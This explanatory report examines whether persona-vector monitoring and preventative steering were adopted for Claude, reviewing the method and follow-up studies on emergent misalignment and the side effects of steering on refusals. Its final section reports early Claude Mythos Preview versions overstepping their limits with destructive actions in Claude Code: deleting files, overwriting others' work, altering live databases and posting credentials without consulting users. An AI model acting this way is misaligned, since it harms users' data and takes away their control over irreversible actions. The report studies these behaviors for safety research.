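# Whether persona-vector monitoring and preventative steering reached deployed Claude models

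## What did the persona-vectors work propose, and what would count as adoption?

Persona vectors are directions in the internal activity of a large language model that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make things up. In August 2025, researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a paper describing an automated method for finding them. Anthropic's post about the paper, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes three uses: monitoring a model's character for changes, preventing training from causing unwanted changes, and flagging training data that would cause them. The researchers demonstrated all three on two small open models from other companies, so separate evidence is needed to show that any of them was later used to develop or operate Claude.

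### Activations, training and system cards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called the token's activation at that layer. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, an activation gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow along which one can move the point.

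Some of these arrows correspond to concepts that people have words for. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this observation to Word2vec, an early system for turning words into lists of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Later research, called representation engineering, contrasted prompts to find directions for honesty and harmlessness in language models' activations. A persona vector is the same kind of direction, but it represents a character trait. An activation's projection is how far it extends along the vector, and researchers use this number to measure how strongly the trait is present.

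Developers build a model like Claude in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and, according to Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, learns to simulate every sort of character in the process. Post-training then makes one of these characters, the Assistant, the one users interact with. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which further adjusts the model's weights (its stored parameters) using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimization: fine-tuning on example answers to instructions, tuning towards responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems with answers a program can check.

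Anthropic already had a way of shaping personality at this point in the process, which it calls character training and added with Claude 3. In Lambert's account, the model writes queries about a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. These steps all operate on text, whereas persona vectors would add a way to measure or change the model's internal activations.

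Outsiders learn about such things mostly from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests, safeguards and risks. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company intends Claude to have, Anthropic promises to be open, for example in its system cards, about where Claude's behavior departs from those intentions. Because that promise is about behavior, Anthropic could keep it in full without listing every tool it used in training.

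### How the pipeline finds a vector

The method takes the name of a trait and a short description in ordinary language. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the next steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it is an evil AI and the other that it is a helpful one. Claude also wrote 40 neutral questions, such as what the model thinks about the treatment of animals, whose answers would reveal the prompted character.

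The target model, the one whose vector the researchers wanted, then answered the questions under both kinds of prompt, ten times for each combination. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, served as the judge of how strongly a response expressed the trait. This leaves two groups of responses, those that show the trait and those that do not. For each response the pipeline records the activations at a given layer and averages them over the tokens of the response. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means. Lambert's formula for it, in a slightly shorter notation, is

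$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \mathbf{m}_{\ell}^{+} - \mathbf{m}_{\ell}^{-}, \qquad \mathbf{m}_{\ell}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{n_{\pm}} \sum_{k=1}^{n_{\pm}} \mathbf{x}_{\ell,k}^{\pm}$$

The plus sign marks responses that show the trait, and the minus sign marks those that do not. The two groups contain $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ responses, respectively. $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,k}$ is the averaged activation of response $k$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{m}_{\ell}$ is the mean of these activations over a group.

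In a toy example with two numbers per activation, two responses with the trait have averaged activations of (6, 5) and (4, 7), and two without it have (0, 4) and (2, 2). The group means are (5, 6) and (1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the persona vector (4, 3), which has length 5. Projecting a new activation onto this vector means multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by 5. An activation of (4, 6) scores (4×4 + 6×3)/5 = 6.8, and one of (2, 2) scores 2.8. The group means score 7.6 and 2.6, so the first activation resembles the responses with the trait and the second resembles those without it.

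The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. If all four responses were in French, and French added 10 to the second number, both means would rise by 10 and the vector would still be (4, 3). But a new French activation would still score 6 points higher than its English equivalent, because the vector has a component along the second number. So a projection means little by itself, and anyone who monitors a model this way needs a baseline from similar text.

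The calculation yields one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, the researchers tried each out by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it generates text:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In the toy case, adding half the vector to (2, 2) gives (4, 3.5) and raises the projection from 2.8 to 5.3. The final persona vector comes from the layer whose vector changes the model's behavior most. In Lambert's example of steering toward "evil", the model gives slightly less ethical advice at an $\alpha$ of 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.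 He adds that nobody has established how high $\alpha$ can usefully go, and that some research suggests the effect eventually declines.

Steering also tests whether a direction influences a trait or merely accompanies it, which a projection alone cannot show. Anthropic reports that injecting the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and that injecting the hallucination vector made them invent facts. These results give it grounds for calling the relationship causal.

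The researchers focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and ran further experiments with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. They say that because the pipeline is automatic, it can in principle produce a vector for any trait someone can describe, but seven traits are a limited test of that claim. In *Persona vectors*, a summary for an online forum, they ask whether linear methods work less well for some traits than for others. They also leave open why vectors extracted from responses that already show a trait can causally influence that trait and predict the effects of fine-tuning.

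### The three proposed uses

Monitoring means computing projections to detect changes in how strongly a model shows a trait, either over a conversation or over training. In the main demonstration, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its response. The projection predicted how strongly the response would express the trait, so a developer could in principle flag a problem before the model responds. This was a fairly easy test because the prompts more or less told the model which character to adopt. A drift that builds up over a long conversation is harder to reproduce in a test. For training, the researchers report a strong correlation between personality changes after fine-tuning and shifts along the matching vectors.

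Fine-tuning on a narrow flaw can change a model's character broadly. After the researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with wrong answers, the models showed more evil, sycophancy and hallucination in unrelated conversations. One remedy is inference-time steering, in which the developer subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait from the finished model's activations as it generates text. This reversed the personality changes but lowered scores on MMLU, a common benchmark of general knowledge. As an alternative, the researchers proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights need not change to produce the trait. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and reports little or no loss on MMLU.

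Flagging happens before training starts. The researchers scored training examples by their projection difference, which measures how much further a response lies along the persona vector than the model's own answer would. They used the scores to predict which datasets would induce which traits. They also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Fine-tuning on the examples that scored highest for a trait produced more of that trait than fine-tuning on random examples did. Some high-scoring examples looked harmless to human readers, and a language model acting as judge had missed them too.

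The three uses differ in how new they were, which affects what one can infer from later documents. *Persona vectors* describes its results on monitoring and controlling a deployed model as consistent with prior work, and presents the training-time intervention and the data flagging as the new applications. If Anthropic later reports that it measured a trait direction in Claude, the idea might have come from this paper or from the older research behind it. Preventative steering is more distinctive. The paper says it builds on earlier proposals to intervene on activations during fine-tuning, but a report of someone adding an unwanted trait's vector to Claude during training would point fairly clearly to this work.

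### Who did the work, and why Claude was not the test subject

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey wrote the paper. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* lists their affiliations as Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and two AI safety organizations, Constellation and Truthful AI. An older personal page describes Chen, the lead author, as a doctoral student at UT Austin. Anthropic says participants in its Fellows program led the research.

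That program pays outside engineers and researchers to work on safety questions with Anthropic mentors. Anthropic introduced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The mentors suggest projects and meet the fellows weekly, so the fellows' papers address questions that Anthropic cares about. But the fellows do not work from Anthropic's offices, and under the pilot's terms they did not work on its private systems.

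The Anthropic Fellows Program's terms probably explain the choice of models. *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, the forum version of the pilot's announcement, restricts all research projects to publicly available APIs and open-source models. Claude's public API gives no access to activations, so a project that has to read and edit them needs a model with publicly downloadable weights. The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A later cohort's terms, in University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, are a little looser, with fellows "primarily" using external infrastructure. A follow-up project through the Fellows program and MATS, another research training program, also used open models. As Anthropic describes it, that work mapped 275 character archetypes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and tracked how the models drifted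 away from the Assistant character over simulated conversations.

The absence of Claude from the original experiments is weak evidence about what Anthropic does internally, because the experiments would look the same whether Anthropic's staff had been running the method on Claude all along or had never tried it. But the Qwen and Llama models tested have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and success on them does not establish that the method works equally well on a much larger model with far more elaborate post-training.

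*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., April 2026) studied internal representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. Its co-authors include Chen and Lindsey, two of the inventors of the persona-vector method, and its only listed affiliation is Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had the expertise and access that adoption would need, which makes adoption plausible but does not show that it happened.

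### What Anthropic said in August 2025

Anthropic's post gives a reason to use persona vectors on Claude but doesn't state that the company had done so or would. Anthropic writes that it tries to shape its models' characteristics in positive ways, but that this is "more of an art than a science", and it calls the vectors a promising tool. The post discusses monitoring in conditional terms, saying that the measurements could allow developers or users to step in when a model drifts. The section whose heading refers to monitoring "during deployment" discusses shifts that can occur while a model is in use and reports the experiment with the graded system prompts. It doesn't describe a monitoring system that Anthropic runs.

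The post's conclusion mentions Claude as an example of a large language model whose personality can go wrong. In the next sentence, which is the closest the post comes to a promise, Anthropic writes that persona vectors give "us some handle" on where models acquire their personalities, how these fluctuate and how to control them better.

VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* cites that sentence to support its report that Anthropic "suggested that they will use this technique" to improve future generations of Claude. But the sentence describes what researchers can now understand and control, and doesn't mention a future model or a decision to use the technique. Judging by its headline, ZME Science's *Anthropic says it's vaccinating its AI with evil data* went further and made the experiment sound like something Anthropic already does to its own product. The Decoder's *Persona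 vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* gives a better reading of the same post, naming the open models and reporting no plan for Claude.

VentureBeat was guessing, though reasonably, since Anthropic had just published a tool for a problem it admits to having. Later articles that repeat the guess add no evidence. The code release, which VentureBeat also reports, lets other developers compute vectors, steer models and vet datasets, but it doesn't show what Anthropic runs internally.

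### Five stages of adoption

"Anthropic uses persona vectors" could mean several different things, because the three proposed uses correspond to five points in a Claude model's lifecycle where the method could be applied. Adoption at each point requires separate evidence.

| Stage | What Anthropic would be doing | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Reading or steering a candidate model along persona vectors to learn how it behaves | A system card or similar document that names the method and the Claude model |
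| Monitoring during training | Tracking projections while training is under way, in time to react to a trait shift | An account of readings from successive points in a training run |
| Data selection | Scoring candidate training data with the vectors and removing or changing what scores badly | A description of such a filter in the preparation of Claude's data |
| Intervention in training | Adding an unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning Claude, as in preventative steering | A statement that a released Claude model went through this |
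| Use on live conversations | Computing projections, or steering, while the released model talks with users | A description of a monitor or control that runs in the product |

The first two stages can both involve snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during training. The stages differ in whether researchers take the reading in time to affect the training run. If they go back to old snapshots after training ends to find out when a trait appeared, that counts as testing a nearly finished model, even if the snapshots are from early in training.

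The procedure should also determine what counts as a persona vector. Someone must contrast responses that show a trait with responses that do not, take the direction between them, and apply it to Claude. An Anthropic document that describes this without using the name would count, though it would be uncertain whether the method came from the 2025 paper. Sparse autoencoder features and probes would not count. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction that an auxiliary network finds by splitting activations into many separately interpretable parts, without anyone naming a trait in advance. A probe is a simple classifier that detects some property from activations, such as whether a request is dangerous. Both are used to read a model's internals, and a report about either is easy to mistake for one about persona vectors.

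Research on Claude also falls outside the five stages unless it feeds into a release. The study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that Anthropic's researchers can extract and examine such representations in a commercial model. Another document would be needed to show that the company used a similar measurement in its decisions about training, releasing or running one.

Adoption at one stage is weak evidence of adoption at the next, because the stages differ greatly in effort and risk. Reading activations in a test leaves the model unchanged, and a few researchers can do it in an afternoon, so little work is wasted if the vectors turn out to be useless. Filtering data changes what the model learns. Preventative steering requires engineers to alter the training process on a run that may be very expensive to repeat. A live monitor has to work on an enormous volume of conversations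 without slowing them down or raising constant false alarms. Pre-release testing would therefore probably come first, and claims that the other four were adopted need considerably stronger evidence.

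## How does preventative steering work, and how far has it been tested?

Preventative steering induces an unwanted trait in a model during training by a means other than changing its weights, so training is less likely to build the trait into them. Since August 2025, several groups have tried it on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary fine-tuning, it usually weakens the trait, often by a lot, though the model may also learn less of what it was supposed to. In a small reinforcement-learning experiment, it stopped the model from learning at all.

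### What the added vector does during training

In fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt and a response that someone else has written. At each token of the response, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. The training algorithm computes a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls. If the responses flatter the user, a model in a more sycophantic internal state predicts them better, so the gradient pushes the weights toward producing that state.

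In preventative steering, the developer adds a multiple of the sycophancy vector to the model's activations, at one or more layers, whenever the model processes a training example. The formula is the same as for steering a finished model. The added vector makes the flattering responses in the training data easier to predict before any weight has changed, so changing the weights to make the model more sycophantic would lower the loss by less. The model can still learn whatever else the data contain. After training, the developer releases the model without the vector.

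A made-up example with a single direction shows the arithmetic. Suppose the training data call for a projection of 3 along the trait vector, and the model starts at 0. Let $w$ be the projection that the weights produce by themselves and $a$ the amount the developer adds. A simple loss for this case, with its gradient, is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + a - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = w + a - 3$$

Training stops changing $w$ when the gradient reaches zero, which happens at $w = 3 - a$.

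| Added in training ($a$) | What the weights learn ($w$) | Total during training ($w + a$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 |

Once the developer removes the vector, only the weights' contribution, shown in the middle column, remains. Adding 2 during training leaves the model with a third of the trait it would otherwise have learned, and adding 3 leaves it with none. Adding 4 makes the weights counteract the trait, so the released model shows less of it than before training. The total is 3 in every row, so the training loss ends equally low each time, and the developer can't use it to judge whether the vector was the right strength.

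Anthropic explains the method as relieving the model of the pressure to change, which matches the row for 3. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as forcing the weights away from the trait to compensate, which matches the row for 4. Both explanations can be true at different steering strengths.

How well preventative steering works in real training has to be tested, for three reasons. The developer adds the same vector at every token, although the trait matters more in some sentences than in others. The vector is an estimate and may include other things besides the trait. The model may also represent part of the trait in directions or layers that the added vector doesn't change.

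### The original experiments and their follow-up

The original researchers tested preventative steering on datasets they had built to induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination, including the mathematics problems with wrong answers. Both preventative steering and inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector after training, lowered the trait scores, but only inference-time steering clearly reduced MMLU scores.

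The toy example doesn't predict that difference, because subtracting 3 from a model that has learned 3 also gives 0. A plausible explanation is that inference-time steering alters the released model's activations at every token, including those where the trait is irrelevant, while a preventatively steered model runs without steering after release.

MMLU is also a limited check, because a model can keep its general knowledge and still fail to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to encourage hallucination. The model previously had no basis for stating these facts, just as it has none for stating invented ones, so training on them could teach either the facts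 themselves or a general readiness to assert things without grounds.

The model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly before training and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it also hallucinated more. Chen and Arditi then increased each kind of steering until hallucination fell back to its original level. At that point, the model got 37% of the new facts right with inference-time steering and 79% with preventative steering, which also left its MMLU score intact. They call the side effects of preventative steering minor. It is clearly the better method, but the drop from 93% to 79% matters if the training was meant to teach those facts.

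They also tried the method on data that needed no correction: correct medical answers and answers the model had generated itself. MMLU scores barely changed, while sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero. The toy example predicts this result. If the data call for no change and the developer adds the vector anyway, the weights learn a negative amount of it. The drop in sycophancy may have had no downside, but the experiment measured only trait scores and MMLU, so it would not have shown whether the model had become contrarian or reluctant to answer.

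### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, also intervenes on activations during training, but deletes the unwanted direction. For a single direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, it replaces each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

This sets the projection along $\mathbf{u}$ to zero. In the toy example, the weights then receive no gradient along the trait direction, because changes there can't affect the loss, so they stay at 0. The developer doesn't have to choose a strength and can't overshoot. However, fitting the data still requires a 3 that the model can't produce, so training has to reduce the loss some other way, ideally by learning the narrow task.

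The two methods also find their directions differently. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CAFT compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, splits the differences into their main components, and has a person or another model read examples to decide which components represent the unwanted concept. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites CAFT's results on emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow bad habit starts misbehaving broadly. In models trained on insecure code, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

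Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that deleting a direction goes too far, since the model may need it for legitimate work. Their method restricts the gradients instead of the activations. They first fine-tune without protection, extract the strongest single pattern from each weight change, and discard that model. Then they train again, removing the same pattern from every gradient. If a model started at 1 on a direction it needs, CAFT would force it to 0 during training, while the gradient method would keep it at 1. On insecure code, this removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept 98% of the task performance. Their proof that the method finds the right pattern assumes that the unwanted trait changes the weights much more than the task does, which won't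 always be true.

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from a trait during training can backfire. When they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned persona, the share of broadly misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions of the same size had no such effect, and the result held over three training seeds. They attribute the increase to openly harmful data, where the persona is only one part of how the model fits the examples. A simpler possible explanation, based on the toy example, is that the weights have to learn 6 if the developer subtracts 3 during training.

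### Tests by other groups

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct independent test. They considered companies that let customers fine-tune a model and can't vet every dataset, but don't want to hand back a broadly malicious model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 examples each, and added an "evil" vector at a strength of 5. They then measured misaligned answers to general questions, which the method should prevent, and misaligned answers to questions from the training domain, which represent what the customer wanted to teach.

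| Training data | 7B, general | 7B, in domain | 32B, general | 32B, in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 → 0.1 | 51.6 → 51.3 | 4.2 → 0.0 | 56.7 → 46.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 3.9 | 40.8 → 0.6 | 31.3 → 0.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 → 0.2 | 51.7 → 29.7 | 35.4 → 0.4 | 64.3 → 3.2 |
| Security | 26.3 → 1.8 | 16.8 → 6.2 | 40.8 → 1.2 | 25.3 → 2.1 |

*Percentage of misaligned answers without and with preventative steering, from single runs by Kaczér and colleagues.*

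The broad misalignment nearly disappeared, falling by 96.6% on average in the smaller model. Much of the narrow learning also disappeared, except on the code data, and the larger model lost more of it. Losing the ability to give bad medical advice is not a problem in itself, but the loss suggests that the evil vector blocks more than a general change of character, and a developer would want to know what else it blocks.

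Preventative steering did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks. The steered 7-billion-parameter model learned algebra with swapped operator symbols about as well as an unsteered one. A common alternative, which penalizes the model for drifting from the original model's outputs, prevented it from learning the swapped versions at all. On reading questions in Faroese, the model scored 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without it.

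Riché and colleagues studied the same tradeoff more broadly, with nine training setups and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The data in each setup taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. For instance, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French, hoping the model would learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Among four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting (telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable there) offered the best tradeoffs. CAFT, which they tested in an adapted form, did worse on average.

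Their own method did somewhat better. It replaces the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small removable set of weights trained to show the unwanted trait. One version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The researchers have an interest in their own method doing well, but in four of the setups they gave preventative steering the best of three candidate vectors, which favors it. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the ranking could change.

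In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned the two original models and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen on data that induce hallucination or sycophancy, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, but refusal rates changed more.

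The hallucination vector had the larger effect. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher in all three. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and the vector may have counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen, the overall HarmBench result didn't change, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%.

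So a vector named for one trait can change another, and the change won't show up in MMLU scores. Most of the changes here looked like safety improvements, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain could come from the model refusing too much. Each result also comes from a single run.

Tang and colleagues suppressed the traits only weakly, though the method worked well elsewhere. At their highest steering strength, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%. This is probably because they steered too weakly. They steered at one layer with a strength of at most 3, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and Kaczér and colleagues used a strength of 5.

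### Scale and dose

Preventative steering takes so little compute that compute is not the main obstacle to using it in production. Kaczér and colleagues needed less than one GPU-hour to calculate a vector for their models, and adding it during training takes almost no extra compute. Yet Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, leave the method out of their study of common safeguards, on the grounds that it and the drift penalty are "not commonly part of production post-training pipelines". Owain Evans co-wrote both that paper and the persona-vectors paper, so the judgment comes from a team familiar with the technique. Their statement describes the industry in general and doesn't settle what Anthropic does.

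The published tests are small by industrial standards. The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and most of the fine-tuning runs used a few thousand examples. Kaczér and colleagues and Riché and colleagues trained with LoRA, which saves compute by training small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. A company building its own model can update all the weights, and the two techniques don't always change a model's character in the same way. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on insecure code with LoRA, it shifted toward the misaligned persona and gave 3.4% misaligned answers. When they updated all the weights on the same data, it shifted slightly away from the persona and gave 0.3%. A steering strength that works with LoRA may well be wrong for full fine-tuning.

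In a small experiment, researchers can easily find the right steering strength by training the model a dozen times and choosing the best result. A developer can't repeat a very expensive training run that way. Pilot runs on smaller models would help, but the right strength may not carry over to a larger one. When Kaczér and colleagues used the same strength on a smaller and a larger model, the larger one lost much more of its learning on the narrow task.

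### Reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, the responses come from a dataset, so the added vector doesn't change them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the algorithm reinforces those that score well. If the vector is active while the model writes, it changes the responses the model learns from.

Kaczér and colleagues tried preventative steering with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 1,000 mathematics problems and GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the higher-scoring answers. Ordinary training raised accuracy on new problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting, which uses a similar idea, caused no loss of accuracy.

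This may be because the models rarely solved the training problems with the vector attached. They answered none correctly at strength 1 and about 11% at strength 5, compared with 93% in ordinary training. GRPO trains a model on the differences between its good and bad answers, so a model that almost never gets one right has very little to learn from.

This was one small experiment on a task with no bad trait to prevent, and results at the higher strength varied by about 10 points between seeds. An obvious variation to try is having the model write its answers without the vector, then adding the vector only when computing the weight updates. Riché and colleagues describe a similar version of inoculation prompting, which uses different prompts for writing and for learning. *VSPO* (2026) combines vector steering with GRPO to deliberately instill a behavior rather than prevent one, so the two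 methods are compatible in principle. Still, companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models, and the results above from ordinary fine-tuning don't carry over to it.

### Several traits and changing weights

A developer would probably want to prevent several traits at once, but Kaczér, Riché, Tang and their colleagues all added one vector per training run. The evidence on combinations comes from steering models after training. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers 36 vectors in combinations of up to four, and reports that both the traits and the coherence of the text suffer as the number grows. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) offers the explanation that each vector comes from unsteered activations, so once one vector has altered them, a second one at a later layer may no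 longer point toward its trait. When vectors are added during training, the weights can adapt to the combination, which might help or produce new side effects.

Vectors may also go out of date. In the experiments above, the researchers calculated a vector before training and kept it fixed. A short fine-tuning run probably changes the model too little for this to matter, but a long post-training process changes it more. However, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model well before the end of pre-training could generally still steer the finished assistant. "Evil" was a partial exception, because its early vectors lost almost all their effect. A developer could also recalculate vectors during training, which takes little compute, at least for small models.

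It is unclear whether the protection survives later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studies a related technique that writes a steering vector permanently into the weights. In its experiments, further fine-tuning could bring the old behavior back while reversing only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Preventative steering changes the weights differently, so it may hold up better or worse. Because production models go through several rounds of training, a developer would have to test the behavior again after each one.

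### Traits that must be named in advance

Preventative steering requires someone to decide in advance which trait to prevent. That is easy for sycophancy, which companies already worry about, but emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it, so nobody would have prepared a vector for it. The gradient method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues finds the unwanted pattern in the weight changes without anyone having to name it, but it requires a complete extra training run.

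The model must also be able to display the trait, because the pipeline compares responses that show it with responses that don't. In three of their nine setups, Riché and colleagues deliberately chose traits that prompts could hardly elicit. The original filter rejected every pair of responses in those setups, so they had to loosen it to get a vector. Preventative steering then worked for a cipher the model didn't know and for hate speech, but failed for sycophancy in a model without assistant training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) likewise reports traits that the standard procedure can't extract, although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model sometimes works. Successful safety training can therefore make the method harder to use, because a model that reliably refuses to show a trait gives the pipeline few examples of it.

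## Were persona vectors used to test Claude before release?

Yes, Anthropic used persona vectors to test at least one model before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, lists them among the tools researchers used to examine the model's internals and links to the 2025 paper. The researchers wanted to know why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while working on code, and found that steering toward traits such as caution made those actions rarer. They presented this as an explanation of the behavior, not a fix for it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners.

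The entry uses the persona-vector method as well as the name. Anthropic describes extracting vectors for "personality traits and/or character archetypes" by contrasting activations from models prompted to act with different personalities. The archetypes probably come from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a follow-up study of open models that used five system prompts for each role and 240 questions to bring the roles out. Anthropic doesn't say how many vectors it extracted from Mythos Preview, or which prompts, questions and layers it used, so the details may differ from the published pipeline.

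The traits that mattered were "perfectionist," "cautious" and "analytical." These are probably easier to extract than traits like evil, because even a model with thorough safety training can presumably act like a perfectionist.

### Resampling destructive actions

The transcripts came from Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs code for a user. Anthropic counted an action as destructive if it was hard or impossible to reverse and the user had either not adequately authorized it or explicitly ruled it out. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete, changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question, and posting private credentials publicly. In each case, the model continued despite an obstacle when it should have stopped to consult the user.

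Destructive actions are rare, so an ordinary test would produce few of them. The researchers took real transcripts of destructive actions from Anthropic's internal use, cut each one just before the action, and had Mythos Preview continue from that point many times. Some continuations contained a destructive action. This was less likely when the continuation began with a block of thinking, in which the model reasons before acting, apparently because the model considered the risks while reasoning. The researchers could measure how often the model reasoned first and how often it did something destructive.

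They then steered the model with a large panel of persona vectors, emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that looked relevant. For the persona and emotion vectors, Anthropic reports the difference between steering toward a vector and steering away from it. As a made-up example, if the model acts destructively in 20% of continuations when steered toward caution and 35% when steered away from it, the difference is −15 percentage points. If strong steering in any direction merely confused the model and made it reckless, both rates would rise by similar amounts and the difference would stay near zero.

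| Vectors | Stopping to think, when steered toward them | Destructive actions, when steered toward them | Activation before a destructive action, without steering | Activation after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer | Lower | Higher |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer | Lower | Mostly unchanged |
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More | Higher | Mostly unchanged |

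*Directions of the effects that Anthropic reports for early versions of Claude Mythos Preview.*

Steering can put a model into states it would never reach by itself, so the fourth column, which covers the unsteered model, matters as much as the two before it. The researchers compared the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless pause to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, the rigor vectors were less active before the destructive actions. This agrees with the steering results, which makes it more likely that these directions play some part in the model's normal behavior.

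For the last column, the researchers gave the same opening text to Mythos Preview and to its base model, which had been pre-trained but not post-trained. The rigor vectors were more active in the post-trained model. Anthropic says this is consistent with post-training having taught the model to deliberate before acting. This comparison measures a trait shift in Claude, as the 2025 paper proposed, but it doesn't show whether anyone took readings in time to affect training.

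### How strong is the result?

Anthropic describes the directions of these effects in the text but shows their sizes only in charts. The researchers also tested many candidates and reported the groups with reliable effects. If enough candidates are tested, some will look effective by chance, though this is less worrying here because the results agree with the unsteered transcripts.

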